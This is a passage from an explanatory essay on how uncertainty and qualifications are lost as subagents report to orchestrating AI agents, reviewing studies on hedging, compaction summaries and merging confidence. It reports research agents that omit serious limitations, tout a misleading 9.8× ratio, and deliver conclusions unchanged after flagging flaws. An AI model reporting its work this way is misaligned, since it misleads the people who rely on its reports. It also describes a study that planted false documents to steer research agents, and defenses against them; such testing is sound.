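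Most models kept their hedges in a similar order across datasets, but largely because Liu and Cohan counted having no hedge as a type of hedge. When they excluded unhedged sentences, the rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, though it did not fall for Qwen3-1.7B. For most models, whether a sentence is hedged is therefore a more consistent signal than which hedge it uses. A subagent may lose little by changing "possibly" to "probably", but it loses the more consistent signal if it deletes the word.

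These were question-answering tasks with a prompt that invited hedges, and nobody has repeated the test on subagents' reports. The measure also treats a model as fully confident if it gives the same wrong answer eleven times. That answer will carry no hedge, and the measure won't count this as an omission.

Agents that do longer work leave out limits they could have found in their own files. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight combinations of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model its tools, on 100 tasks drawn from published science. In each of the 800 runs, one agent worked alone from the first hypothesis to the final report. Another agent then read the code, logs, data and report from every run and sorted the failures into 45 patterns.

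In 62.2% of the runs, the judging agent found that the report omitted a limitation serious enough to undermine its findings. In one such run, the task called for a measure of prediction error. The agent doing the task, which ran on GLM-5.2, instead built a model of how small firms adopt technology and ranked the barriers they face. The ranking followed from weights that the agent had set by hand. The report's limitations section listed five points, so it would look careful to a reader skimming for caveats, but it mentioned neither the hand-set weights nor the fact that the study had answered a different question.

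In a more striking case, an agent running on DeepSeek V4 Pro compared a standard object detector, a program that finds and labels things in images, with a modified one and reported a "9.8× improvement". The standard detector scored 0.015 and the modified one 0.15 on mAP, a measure that runs from 0 to 1, and a usable detector needs far more than 0.5. The ratio is correct, like the 12% in the cache example, but neither detector works. The modified detector was also larger and slower, and the agent had tested both on synthetic data.

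The agent's decision file described the absolute scores as low and then called the relative comparison "the robust finding". The agent never wrote that a ratio between two failing detectors is very weak evidence about the modification. If a subagent sent only the ratio, the orchestrator could not recover the scores, because an improvement from 0.09 to 0.88 gives the same ratio of 9.8.

Fei and colleagues also found that agents identified a severe flaw in their own work but delivered the conclusion unchanged in 660 of the 800 runs (82.5%), far more often than they left a limit unrecorded. One agent reported that a simple model forecast a building's heating and cooling load with 22.4% lower error than a neural network. The network had barely learned anything, explaining under 8% of the variation in the data, and the agent called the headline finding "uninterpretable" in its review section.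 The abstract still opened with the 22.4% figure. An orchestrator that received only the abstract would not see the retraction.

These rates deserve some caution. On 50 runs that people labelled, the judging agent agreed with the human labels fairly well (kappa 0.75), but Fei and colleagues do not report agreement for each pattern. They also consider the group of patterns that includes the 82.5% figure less certain than the others, because labelling it takes more judgment. And a subagent with one narrow question might do better than an agent that has to produce a whole paper.

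### Doubts cut for length

The best test of what a handoff loses comes from privacy research. *Facts Without Rules* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent that summarizes a conversation keeps the rules attached to each fact, such as "for the coordinator only". It uses 36 scenarios in seven fields, including scheduling, human resources and medical administration. Each has a short transcript containing, on average, one fact that the next agent needs for its task and two qualifications, which the paper calls boundary markers. A model turns the transcript into a handoff, and a second agent has to work from that.

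A judge model, GPT-5.5 Thinking, compared each handoff with its transcript and gave every marker a score $s_m$: 1 if the handoff preserved it, 0.75 if it paraphrased it, 0.35 if it weakened it and 0 if it left it out. Marker survival is the average over the set $M$ of markers in the transcript:

$$\sigma_b = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M}s_m.$$

A handoff that keeps one of two markers word for word and drops the other scores 0.5. The judge scored the facts needed for the task the same way, giving a second average, $\sigma_{\mathrm{op}}$. On 100 items that two of the researchers labelled, the judge matched their labels 92% of the time (kappa 0.74).

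The models wrote handoffs first in free text and then under limits of 40 and 25 words.

| Model | Markers, free text | Markers, 40 words | Markers, 25 words | Task facts, 25 words |
| :- | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.976 | 0.919 | 0.690 | 0.997 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.781 | 0.774 | 0.580 | 0.972 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.939 | 0.711 | 0.557 | 0.977 |

Wang and colleagues summarize the effect as a fall in marker survival from about 0.80 to 0.57, close to DeepSeek's result. GPT-5-mini kept more markers at every length. Under the 25-word limit, the three models left out between 25% and 39% of the markers entirely but no task facts. A larger flagship model did no better, scoring 0.526 on markers and 0.983 on facts.

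Most of the 72 markers restrict disclosure, and only 14 are hedges in the sense used here, such as "Probably caused by a home-network issue; not confirmed". Wang and colleagues scored the four kinds of marker separately for two of the models. The table compares the average score over five ordinary handoff formats with the score under the 25-word limit.

| Kind of marker | Number | GPT-5-mini, ordinary | GPT-5-mini, 25 words | DeepSeek, ordinary | DeepSeek, 25 words |
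| :- | -: | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| Who may receive the fact | 24 | 0.951 | 0.806 | 0.907 | 0.815 |
| What not to disclose | 24 | 0.977 | 0.865 | 0.888 | 0.675 |
| Hedge | 14 | 0.943 | 0.482 | 0.836 | 0.375 |
| Whose information it is | 10 | 0.925 | 0.285 | 0.855 | 0.075 |

Hedges fared much worse than the average suggests. Under the tight limit, GPT-5-mini's score for hedges fell by almost half and DeepSeek's by more than half, while rules about who may receive a fact lost little. The markers that did worst indicate whose information a fact is, as in "Alex told me this privately", so they are partly attributions. With 14 hedges per model, one hedge that goes from preserved to absent moves the score by 0.07, so the exact figures mean little. But hedges did worse than audience rules by more than 0.3 in both models.

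These results are hard to carry over to real subagents because the transcripts are short, averaging 29 words. Although a 25-word limit requires little shortening, the models wrote well below it, and their handoffs had 45% (GPT-5-mini) and 64% (DeepSeek) fewer tokens than the transcripts. The free-text handoffs were longer than the transcripts, about three times as long for GPT-5-mini and 1.6 times for DeepSeek, so the high survival rates at the start of the comparison come from handoffs that did not condense anything.

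The subagent in Anthropic's simulated session returned about one token for every fifteen it read. Compressing that much could remove more qualifications than these experiments show. It might also remove fewer, because a 420-token report has room for a sentence about an untested condition and a 25-word report may not. The experiments don't show which effect is stronger.

Wang and colleagues also read too much into one statistic. Across 180 handoffs per model, the two survival scores were almost uncorrelated (−0.04 for GPT-5-mini and 0.09 for DeepSeek), which they take as a sign that facts and markers survive independently. But the fact score was nearly always close to 1, and a score that hardly varies can't correlate strongly with anything. It is also unsurprising that the models kept the facts, since most scenarios have only one, and a handoff without it would be useless. The difference between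 the two average scores is better evidence.

Wang and colleagues applied the same measure to 493 agent records from PrivacyLens, an existing privacy dataset, to check that the result didn't depend on their own writing. Marker survival was lower, at 0.47 in free text and 0.28 in short free text, while the fact score stayed at 0.95 or above. The markers in PrivacyLens are all rules about who may receive information, so this test doesn't show whether hedges survive.

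Losses can add up along a chain of agents. In 12 of the scenarios, Wang and colleagues passed the information through three handoffs. When each agent received the whole previous handoff, marker survival declined only slightly, and the decline could have been due to chance. When each agent recalled only part of it, survival fell between the first and third handoffs by 0.38 for GPT-5-mini and 0.28 for DeepSeek, with wide margins of error. Agents also rarely restored a missing rule. In 40 handoffs written without a privacy cue, agents added language restricting the sensitive fact in only 3, and passed the fact on in nearly all.

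### How far the privacy results apply to doubts

The rest of *Facts Without Rules* is about what the second agent disclosed and is not evidence about hedging. In the main test, Wang and colleagues gave that agent a sensitive fact and one of five versions of the rule, then counted how often it revealed the fact in 48 outputs.

| Version of the rule | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-R1-32B | Qwen3-32B |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
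| No rule | 44 | 38 | 35 |
| "Use discretion" | 35 | 24 | 18 |
| "Please consider not disclosing" | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| The fact is confidential | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Do not disclose the fact | 2 | 2 | 1 |

"Use discretion" is a vague instruction, not a vague hedge as the paper calls it, because it expresses no doubt about whether anything is true. The experiment shows that an agent follows a specific restriction much more reliably than a general appeal to caution. By analogy, "heavy load not tested" might influence the next agent more than "results may vary". The analogy is weak in one respect, though, because "do not disclose" specifies what to do, whereas a hedge indicates only how far to trust a claim and leaves the agent to decide how to act on it.

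Other tests in the paper support the importance of explicit rules. When the handoff contained the sensitive fact and an explicit rule, the second agent revealed the fact in 2 of 48 outputs for GPT-5-mini and 1 of 48 for DeepSeek. The counts were 48 and 37 without the rule, and 44 and 38 with a vague rule. Even without a handoff, a single agent that read the original transcript, rules included, revealed the fact in 20 of 48 outputs for GPT-5-mini and 11 of 48 for DeepSeek.

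Wang and colleagues also tried several protections. With instructions and fixed formats for the handoff writer, disclosures still occurred in 58 of 288 outputs for GPT-5-mini and 42 of 288 for DeepSeek. Software that deleted the forbidden phrases stopped every exact disclosure, but two outside annotators agreed that 10 of 130 sampled outputs still revealed the secret in other words. The most effective protection was labeling each fact with its permitted audiences, which cut disclosures to 0 of 48 for both models. The researchers derived these labels from their own answer key. With 30% of the labels wrong, disclosures rose to 11 and 15, and with the labels reversed, they rose to 44 and 38.

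That last protection works because a program can check whether the reader is on the list of permitted readers and, if not, withhold the fact. It has no obvious equivalent for doubt. A program can't use a label such as "tested on one machine" to determine what to withhold, because whether that limit matters depends on the decision being made.

### Templates with no place for a doubt

A summary prompt that lists what to include also influences what a model leaves out. For example, OpenAI's Codex keeps the user's earlier instructions alongside the summary during compaction, according to *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026). A limit the user stated therefore remains in the user's own words, while one from a test log or the agent's notes remains only if the summary includes it.

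The Codex prompt requests the progress and decisions so far, the constraints, the remaining steps and the data needed to continue, but nothing about uncertainty. Suppose an agent had to write this summary midway through the invented cache benchmark. It would naturally report under progress that it had measured the library, and give the 12% under data. The constraints would probably be the team's requirements. The missing heavy-load test could go under the remaining steps, but only if the agent planned to run it. The slower fifth run has no natural place in the list, though a careful model could still mention it.

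Codex's compaction prompt is typical in asking for decisions or next steps. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026) collects 29 compaction prompts from widely used agent systems, and 21 of them ask for these. A model given such a prompt has to supply decisions and plans. The summary leaves out where each one came from, so the agent that continues from it can't tell which rest on something a tool returned and which the summarizing model worked out for itself.

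Min and Chen measured how often this happens in OpenClaw, an open-source agent system. They ran 90 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps, three times each with GPT-5.6 Luna. The runs produced 667 summaries containing 26,881 entries under five headings, and no heading was for doubts. A separate model judged whether each entry contained information from a tool's output or the previous summary.

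| Heading | Entries | Entries without such a source |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Exact identifiers | 14,444 | 3.4% |
| Constraints and rules | 4,183 | 11.1% |
| Decisions | 4,270 | 21.0% |
| Open to-dos | 2,600 | 67.7% |
| Pending user requests | 1,384 | 86.1% |

The high figures at the bottom include entries that only restated the user's request, because the user's original instruction, which stays visible to the agent after compaction, did not count as a source. Min and Chen also describe the percentages as upper bounds, because their judge tends to miss sources that exist. Entries without a source were correct about as often as the others (90.6% compared with 92.2%), so a missing source is a poor sign that an entry is wrong. But the agent has no indication of which entries to check before it acts on them.

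In this set of runs, 44 failed, and Min and Chen set aside 9 because the benchmark's solution was faulty. In 29 of the remaining 35, the failing action carried out an entry in the summary. Of these entries, 22 had no support in any tool output, 3 contradicted a tool output, and 4 were supported. In one run, the user had asked the agent to reply to a friend with movie titles "as per their request". The summary recorded a plan to send the friend the list of movies, and the agent sent every title in the note, including some the friend had not asked for.

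The phrase "as per their request" is a condition, so losing it is the kind of fault this section covers, but it is not a hedge. None of the 29 failures was classed as a lost hedge. In 15 of them, the summary restated the task with a different meaning, as in the movie example. In 5 it invented something for the agent to deliver, and in 3 it stated something that contradicted the tool results. The other 6 either carried forward an earlier choice by the agent or presented a partial result as complete, and this last fault comes closest to dropping a note about what nobody checked.

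The finding does not show that these entries caused 29 failures, because an agent given a list of next steps will usually carry one out whether the run succeeds or fails, and there is no matching count for the successful runs. In another AppWorld task, the user wanted a copy of yesterday's habit log, "except I did not meditate today". The summary turned this into a decision to omit meditation, and the agent deleted the line when it should have changed the answer to "no". That happened in two of three runs, but the third succeeded with the same entry in its summary. Min and Chen conclude that such an entry makes an error more likely but not certain, and their method of deleting entries without a source made agents more reliable. The diagnosis rests on one summarizing system, 10 task scenarios, and labels assigned by language models, although two rounds of labelling agreed on every run.

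Adding room for qualifications to a template sometimes helps preserve them. On the PrivacyLens records, Wang and colleagues compared free text with a template that kept the facts needed for the task separate from their context. Free text shortened the records by 45% and the template by 36%, but marker survival was 0.47 with free text and 0.79 with the template. The small difference in length can't explain much of that gap. In their own scenarios, the template raised DeepSeek's score from 0.78 to 0.95, while GPT-5-mini was already near the maximum. A stricter format with a dedicated field for markers did less well than the template, and GPT-5-mini scored lower with it (0.938) than with free text.

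A field also does nothing if the agent leaves it empty. The agents Fei and colleagues studied kept a structured record of their work, with one field for the study's weakest point and another for what would change the agent's mind. One agent, running on GLM-5.2, built a weather model that only partly reproduced the claimed gain. It delivered its record with both fields still marked "To be filled in Stage F", the review stage it never carried out.

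## What does an orchestrator do with the doubts that reach it?

Some doubts reach the orchestrator as a "probably", a percentage or a note about an untested condition. With only one report, the orchestrator can pass the doubt on, act on it or lose it. With several, it also has to work out how sure to be of the combined conclusion, which can be more certain than any single report or less certain than every one of them.

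### Relaying a single report

The most direct test is *Lost in Communication* (ICML 2026). The researchers had an orchestrator relay a subagent's reply and applied four standard uncertainty estimators to both agents. They tested three open-weight models on tasks that required recalling facts, estimating magnitudes or using tools. The orchestrator's uncertainty correlated only weakly with the subagent's, even when the researchers held the relayed content fixed. They call this failure vanishing uncertainty.

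Standard uncertainty estimators measure how unsure a model is about its own output, for example by comparing several sampled answers, as Liu and Cohan did. Suppose a subagent guesses that a building opened in 1931 and reports the date without a hedge. If a user then asks for the date, the orchestrator will probably write 1931 every time. Because its answers will hardly vary, the estimator will show little uncertainty, even if the subagent's guess was wild.

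The result concerns measured uncertainty, so it doesn't show how often orchestrators drop words like "may". The two agents' confidence shouldn't always match, since an orchestrator that knows the subject can have good reason to be surer than its subagent. But a system that uses only the orchestrator's measured confidence to decide what to double-check will miss many doubts that began in a subagent.

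Models can make good use of explicitly stated doubts. In *Tell Me How Sure You Are*, Chatterjee, Buyukates and Ghosh (2026) gave models lists of features and asked them to name a bird species, recognize a type of place or decide whether a skin lesion was malignant. People had recorded the birds' features, a general vision model had scored the features of the places, and specially trained classifiers had assessed the lesions. The researchers ran every case twice on the same evidence, with and without each source's own certainty. For the birds, that certainty was given as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely", which are close to the hedges in a subagent's report.

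The table shows the macro-F1 scores of the three text-only models without and with the certainty labels. Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 1 and weights every category equally.

| Model | Birds (7 species) | Places | Skin lesions |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.47 → 0.54 | 0.61 → 0.87 | 0.51 → 0.60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.58 → 0.64 | 0.86 → 0.92 | 0.60 → 0.63 |
| Phi-4-14B | 0.69 → 0.74 | 0.82 → 0.88 | 0.54 → 0.55 |

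Every test score rose, though Phi-4's gain on skin lesions was only a quarter of a point out of 100 and the places test had 80 images. The labels helped because they applied to particular features, which a general warning that some of the evidence is weak would not have done. On the places task, attaching scores to the right features beat attaching them to the wrong ones by 14 to 20 points.

The sources' uncertainty also helped predict whether the model's final answer would be correct, but it did not correlate with the model's own uncertainty. This agrees with *Lost in Communication*, although this experiment involved no subagents. A doubt can evidently improve a decision without making the model that receives it measurably less sure. The experiment used small open models and labeled each piece of evidence separately, which is clearer than a doubt partway through a prose report.

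### Many states of doubt, one clean answer

A subagent that was nearly certain and one that was almost guessing can send exactly the same report. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds its argument on this. It defines confidence laundering as what happens when a shaky decision takes on a neat form, such as a complete search query or a fluent answer, and the next agent then trusts it too much. It is a position paper, supported by a few small tests.

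They describe the subagent's state before it commits as a probability distribution $\pi$ over the possible outputs. The handoff is a function $\Phi$ that selects one of them, $y^* = \Phi(\pi)$. In their example, an agent has to choose among three search queries. In one state it gives them probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, and in another 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. It sends the first query in both cases:

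$$\Phi(\pi_1) = \Phi(\pi_2) = q_1.$$

Entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, is 0.23 for the first state and 1.10 for the second, which is almost exactly the maximum for three options. But any estimate $g$ that the next agent makes from the query alone must be the same for both states, because $g(\Phi(\pi_1)) = g(\Phi(\pi_2))$, so the agent cannot recover the difference by reasoning more about the query.

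This argument is correct, but it applies only when the handoff contains just the chosen output. A subagent that writes "two other queries looked about as good" has passed on most of what the orchestrator needs. The orchestrator can also run the other queries itself and get information that doesn't depend on $y^*$ alone. Shi and colleagues accept that written caveats and later checks are useful, but note that a caveat may leave out part of the uncertainty and a check can't reconstruct the state that produced the output. The argument also doesn't establish whether the next agent will be overconfident. An orchestrator that gave every unexplained answer a modest amount of trust would be right on average, though it would trust good answers too little and bad ones too much.

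The experiments in this paper provide only limited evidence on whether agents are overconfident. In one, Shi and colleagues gave several language models an upstream output with and without a signal of its uncertainty and compared their overconfidence. They report that the signal reduced overconfidence in every model, but the text doesn't include the number of examples or the size of the reduction, so the test supports little beyond the direction of the effect.

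The other experiment is more detailed, but it used only one very small model, Qwen-1.5B, and 600 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that each require several facts. The model searched the web and answered each question 20 times. If its answers varied widely in meaning, the researchers labelled it uncertain on that question. A separate predictor then tried to predict the label from what the model had handed over. The predictor was scored by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random uncertain case above a random certain one, so 0.5 is chance.

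| What the predictor received | AUROC | Accuracy |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Final answer only | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| Answer and an uncertainty score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| Answer and a description of the uncertainty in words | 0.785 | 79.2% |

A signal taken from the model's hidden states did even better. Among the forms that an ordinary report could contain, a description in words did best, which is encouraging for anyone who wants subagents to explain their doubts. The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look, though, because the paper classes 79% of the 600 questions as highly uncertain under a strict threshold. If the predictor had to recover those labels, a rule that always answered "uncertain" would have been 79% accurate, which is better than the answer alone and equal to the description in words.

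### What "patients benefit" tells an orchestrator

Sometimes the orchestrator receives a claim that was never hedged and has to guess how far it applies. Suppose that in a trial, 55 of 100 patients improved on a drug and 40 of 100 improved on a placebo, so the drug made a difference to about 15 patients in 100. "Patients benefit" is a natural summary, and few readers would call it false. But an orchestrator that takes it to mean that nearly all patients benefit will give bad advice about a single patient, especially if the drug has side effects.

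*Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2025) compared how laypeople, scientists and two models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek, interpret such generic claims. Laypeople judged them more generalizable and more credible than most scientists did, and the models' ratings were higher still. A generic claim doesn't imply a fixed quantity, so the scientists' reading isn't automatically correct. But scientists often write these claims, and a reader who infers more than the writer intended is likely to be wrong.

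Peters and Chin-Yee had already found that most of the models they tested make generic claims more readily in their summaries than the source texts do. If models also interpret such claims more broadly than scientists do, a subagent and an orchestrator would both overstate the finding. The subagent would turn "15 more patients in 100" into "patients benefit", and the orchestrator would turn that into something close to "the patient will benefit". No one has tested the two steps together, and how a model rates a sentence may differ from how it uses the sentence in a longer task.

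An orchestrator can also have doubts of its own about a report and still not act on them. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured how probable a model found each possible answer before it saw any outside evidence, then showed it an answer from a tool or another source. They ran over ten million trials on twelve models in eight fields. Their results fit a simple rule. If $q(y)$ is the probability that the model first gave to answer $y$, its probability after evidence $e$ is

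$$p(y \mid e) \propto q(y)^{w} \exp \phi_e(y),$$

where $\phi_e$ is the push toward the proposed answer and is zero for every other answer. (Kawada and Kellis write $1 + a$ for $w$.) The exponent $w$ determines how much of its original view the model keeps. A receiver that followed the laws of probability would have $w = 1$, but in arithmetic tasks $w$ was between 0.20 and 0.65 for the nine models measured.

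If a model first considers its own answer nine times as likely as the one a tool proposes, then at $w = 0.4$ its preference shrinks to $9^{0.4}$, or about 2.4 to 1, before the push from the evidence counts. A much weaker push is then enough to make it switch to the tool's answer. The models kept more of their own view when the same number came from a user than from a tool, which matters in systems that deliver a subagent's report as a tool result.

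Checking the proposed answer did not reliably help. On logic problems, models that correctly rejected an answer when asked to judge it still adopted it 93% to 100% of the time when they had to solve the problem. Models were also more easily persuaded by the kinds of errors they tend to make themselves. An orchestrator and its subagents often run on the same model, so the orchestrator may be especially likely to believe a subagent's mistakes. However, the proposed answers in these experiments were not subagent reports, and it is unknown whether hedging them would make models less likely to adopt them.

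### When merging should lower or raise confidence

Suppose three subagents each report a finding that is 70% likely, and a plan works only if all three findings are true. For the invented cache library, they might be that the library is fast enough, that it works with the existing code and that its license allows commercial use. If the findings are independent, the chance that all three hold is

$$0.7 \times 0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.343,$$

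or about 34%. An orchestrator that writes "all three are likely, so the plan will probably work" has roughly doubled the true chance, even though it kept every hedge. Without independence the answer can be anywhere from 10% to 70%. It is 70% if the three findings are always true or false together, and 10% if no two of them are ever false at once, because the three separate 30% chances of failure then add up to 90%.

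Merging works the other way when several reports support the same claim. Here it helps to work with odds. A report that a claim is 70% likely gives odds of 7 to 3. If the claim had even odds before anyone looked, and two reports rest on independent evidence, their odds multiply:

$$\frac{7}{3} \times \frac{7}{3} = \frac{49}{9} \approx 5.4,$$

which is a probability of about 84%. The orchestrator can then be surer than either subagent. If both subagents read the same web page and took the same thing from it, the second report adds nothing and the probability stays at 70%.

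Each subagent's 70% already includes the claim's starting odds $o_0$, so if those weren't even, the orchestrator has to divide by them once to avoid counting them twice. For two independent reports with odds $o_1$ and $o_2$, the merged odds are $o_1 o_2 / o_0$. The table shows what two reports of 70% combine to under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Probability after merging |
| :- | -: |
| Independent evidence, claim 50% likely beforehand | 84% |
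| Independent evidence, claim 20% likely beforehand | 96% |
| Independent evidence, claim already 70% likely beforehand | 70% |
| Both subagents relied on the same source, claim 50% likely beforehand | 70% |
| Independent evidence, claim 50% likely beforehand, but the subagents' "70%" findings are right only 55% of the time | 60% |

The orchestrator could receive the same two sentences in every row. To tell the rows apart, it needs to know where each finding came from, what each subagent assumed at the start and how often findings stated with that confidence turn out right. A simple rule, such as capping confidence at the level of the least certain report, doesn't solve the problem because it would give 70% for the three-part plan, twice the correct figure, and 70% for two independent reports that together justify 84%.

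The last row concerns calibration, and *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* offers some evidence on it from collaborative maze-solving. Agents with different private information did better when they exchanged calibrated probabilities than when they exchanged only proposed actions. This advantage could disappear when the probabilities were biased, but correcting the bias afterwards improved the agents' decisions.

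Coarse confidence marks leave out much of the information needed to merge reports. In one set-up in *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), a downstream agent combines two upstream reports. The prompt tells each upstream agent to keep its answer free of extra qualifiers, quote up to two supporting sentences, and mark its confidence high if the answer is more likely right than wrong and low otherwise. An answer with a 51% chance of being right gets the same mark as one with a 99% chance. If a claim starts at even odds, two independent reports marked high could therefore justify 52% confidence in it or 99.99%. The prompt also asks for a short analysis of the uncertainty, which could make up for this if the agent writes something specific.

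### Sources that overlap

Reports are seldom fully independent or exact copies. For errors that follow a normal distribution with the same variance, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a standard formula. If the errors of any two reports have correlation $\rho$, then $k$ reports are worth

$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, five reports are worth 1.67 independent reports, and no number of reports is worth more than 2. An orchestrator could send out twenty subagents to read articles based on the same press release and learn little more than it would have from three.

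Shao and colleagues then tested how well models merge overlapping reports when the exact answer is known. In each artificial case, the model received six reports about a yes-or-no fact, three from each of two sources. Each report had a 65% chance of being right, but the researchers varied how often reports from the same source were wrong together. The table shows their exact values for three agreeing reports from one source. The last column converts these values into a probability for a claim that started at even odds.

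| Correlation between reports from one source | Worth in independent reports | Probability that the claim is true |
| :- | -: | -: |
| 0 | 3.00 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 (copies) | 1.00 | 65% |

The researchers gave four models 2,976 such cases, 744 at each level of correlation, and told them how reliable and how dependent the reports were. They compared the models' ordinary answers with their answers when told to count only the earliest report from each source, as developers sometimes instruct models to do to prevent double counting.

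When reports from the same source erred independently, the instruction to count each source once made the strongest models less accurate. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed it almost exactly in all 744 cases, and their mean squared distance from the correct probability rose by 0.044. Following the instruction exactly gives an error of 0.044 in these cases, so their answers without it must have been almost exactly right. For example, if all six reports agree and the claim starts at even odds, the correct probability is about 98%, but counting each source once gives about 78%.

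The smaller models responded differently. GPT-6 Luna followed the instruction in only 165 of the same 744 cases, yet its answers moved closer to the correct ones. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the instruction was harmful when the reports were independent and helpful when they were copies, with the effect changing somewhere between correlations of 0.3 and 0.6. The best merging instruction for an orchestrator therefore depends on the model and on how much the subagents' sources overlap.

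The two strongest models answered almost perfectly, so at least some current models can do this arithmetic when the prompt states the reliability and dependence of every report as numbers, but a real orchestrator usually gets neither. Telling it that two reports share an origin may not be enough, since Shao and colleagues cite two other studies in which models recognized such cues but didn't necessarily use them.

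Reports can depend on each other in ways that their text doesn't show. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) discusses AI agents that write many research papers on whether another AI system is safe, which someone must then combine into an overall judgment. If the papers share an uncertain assumption, treating them as independent can make danger look unlikely even when every paper is correct. Papers can also be dependent as a group when no two of them are correlated, so an orchestrator that compared its reports in pairs could miss the problem.

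### How existing systems merge reports

Agents that merge drafts tend to be prompted to look for agreement but not to check what it rests on. In *MAVEN* (2026), one agent combines drafts that several others wrote from the same plan into a single "consensus draft". Its instructions are to find the information on which all the drafts agree, then their contradictions and any valuable information that appears in only one. For a contradiction, the agent may describe both sides or choose the one with stronger evidence. The prompt has no instruction to check whether the drafts used the same sources or how sure each writer was. If every draft repeats a mistake from the plan, the prompt steers the agent toward treating that mistake as a point of agreement.

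Some systems merge by formula. In *MediHive* (2026), a system for medical questions, agents debate for a limited number of rounds. If they still disagree at the end, the system adds up the confidence scores $c_i$ of all agents that gave the same answer,

$$S(a) = \sum_{i:\, a_i = a} c_i,$$

and the score decides which answer wins. Suppose that on a yes-or-no question three agents answer yes with a confidence of 0.55 and one answers no with 0.95. Yes wins by 1.65 to 0.95. But if the confidences are calibrated, the agents independent and the starting odds even, the three weak votes together give odds of only 1.8 to 1 for yes, while the strong one gives 19 to 1 for no. The combined evidence then favors no by about 10 to 1. Adding confidences rewards the number of agents, which is also the quantity that shared sources inflate.

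An orchestrator also can't safely adopt the confidence of the agent that wins a debate. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (2026) studied debates between two agents and found that the winner's confidence was miscalibrated and poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. That confidence didn't account for the other agent's evidence or the earlier round of debate. Combining both agents' confidences separated right answers from wrong ones better, and correcting for the dependence between them determined how well calibrated the result was.

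Few systems go that far. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of ways to train such systems, calls merging by summary "lossy and uncalibrated". None of the methods it covers explicitly modeled the uncertainty of subagents' claims. Another survey, *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026), describes how a handoff can preserve a measure of uncertainty but lose track of which claim it applies to. For example, one subagent might be 90% sure of the cause of a fault and another 60% sure of the repair. If the orchestrator writes "the cause is X and the repair is Y (moderate confidence)", the reader can't tell that only the repair is in serious doubt.

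A test with real subagents supports sending the orchestrator more than conclusions. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), subagents sent the orchestrator a summary of their state, a request for a change and supporting evidence from their tools. Removing any one of these parts lowered success on the GAIA2 benchmark. Success fell most without the evidence, which the orchestrator needed to judge how reliable a report was. The state summary covered progress and obstacles as well as uncertainty, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of a doubt. Each result also averages only two runs.

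### False conclusions in research agents

Deep research agents, which search the web in many steps, collect notes and then write a report, show what can happen when merging goes wrong in a long task. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) planted documents that supported a false conclusion among the sources available to such agents. They tested two open-source systems, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three models, on 100 research tasks. A report counted as adopting the conclusion only if it endorsed it, not if it only mentioned or refuted it. A model judged the reports, and its labels matched human labels on 99.7% of a sample of 300.

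Without a planted document, no report reached the false conclusion, but with one, 54.7% did. Adding more documents made little difference, with 61.0% for three and 58.3% for five, so the agents were not simply counting how many documents agreed. They had no good reason to, since a single model had written all the documents for a task from one plan, and five carried no more independent evidence than one. The number of documents mattered more for Gemini Deep Research, a commercial system, whose rate rose from 27% with one document to 54% with three.

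The timing of the document mattered far more than the number of copies.

| When the false document arrived | Reports that adopted its conclusion |
| :- | -: |
| Before research began | 40.5% |
| During research | 44.2% |
| Just before the final report | 85.5% |

An agent may discard or never use a document it finds early, because later findings compete with it, but a late document goes straight into the synthesis. WebThinker, which compresses its evidence and drafts its report section by section, resisted early misleading documents better than DeerFlow (27.7% against 53.3%) but lost that advantage at the last stage. Zhu and colleagues suggest that compression may have removed some of the misleading material, so a lossy handoff can occasionally protect a system from bad evidence. The timing result suggests that an orchestrator may give the last report to arrive the least scrutiny.

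The researchers planted only documents that five models with web search had all classified as misleading. Three of those models also powered the agents that later adopted the false conclusions, so the agents could have recognized the documents as misleading. Judging one document is easier than writing a long report, but this failure resembles the gap that Kawada and Kellis found between checking an answer and using it.

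The planted documents stated their conclusions confidently, so this is evidence about how agents synthesize sources, not about whether they drop hedges. It does show that agents respond to how a source looks. They adopted the conclusions of documents styled as research papers in 61.0% of tasks, compared with 37.5% for those styled as social media posts. An orchestrator that receives only a subagent's conclusion can't see even these rough signs of quality, so a claim from a post may look the same as a claim from a journal.

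Zhu and colleagues also tried two defenses on DeerFlow, where 60% to 76% of reports had adopted the false conclusion, depending on the model. Prompting the agent to verify its sources reduced that to 37–57%. Adding a second agent to check the finished report claim by claim reduced it to 20–58%. Using both defenses worked best for two models, but for Intern-S1-Pro the rate was 62%, higher than with either defense alone. The checking agent searched the same pool of sources as the first and could find the planted document again, in which case its agreement was not independent evidence.

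## Why do qualifications drop out?

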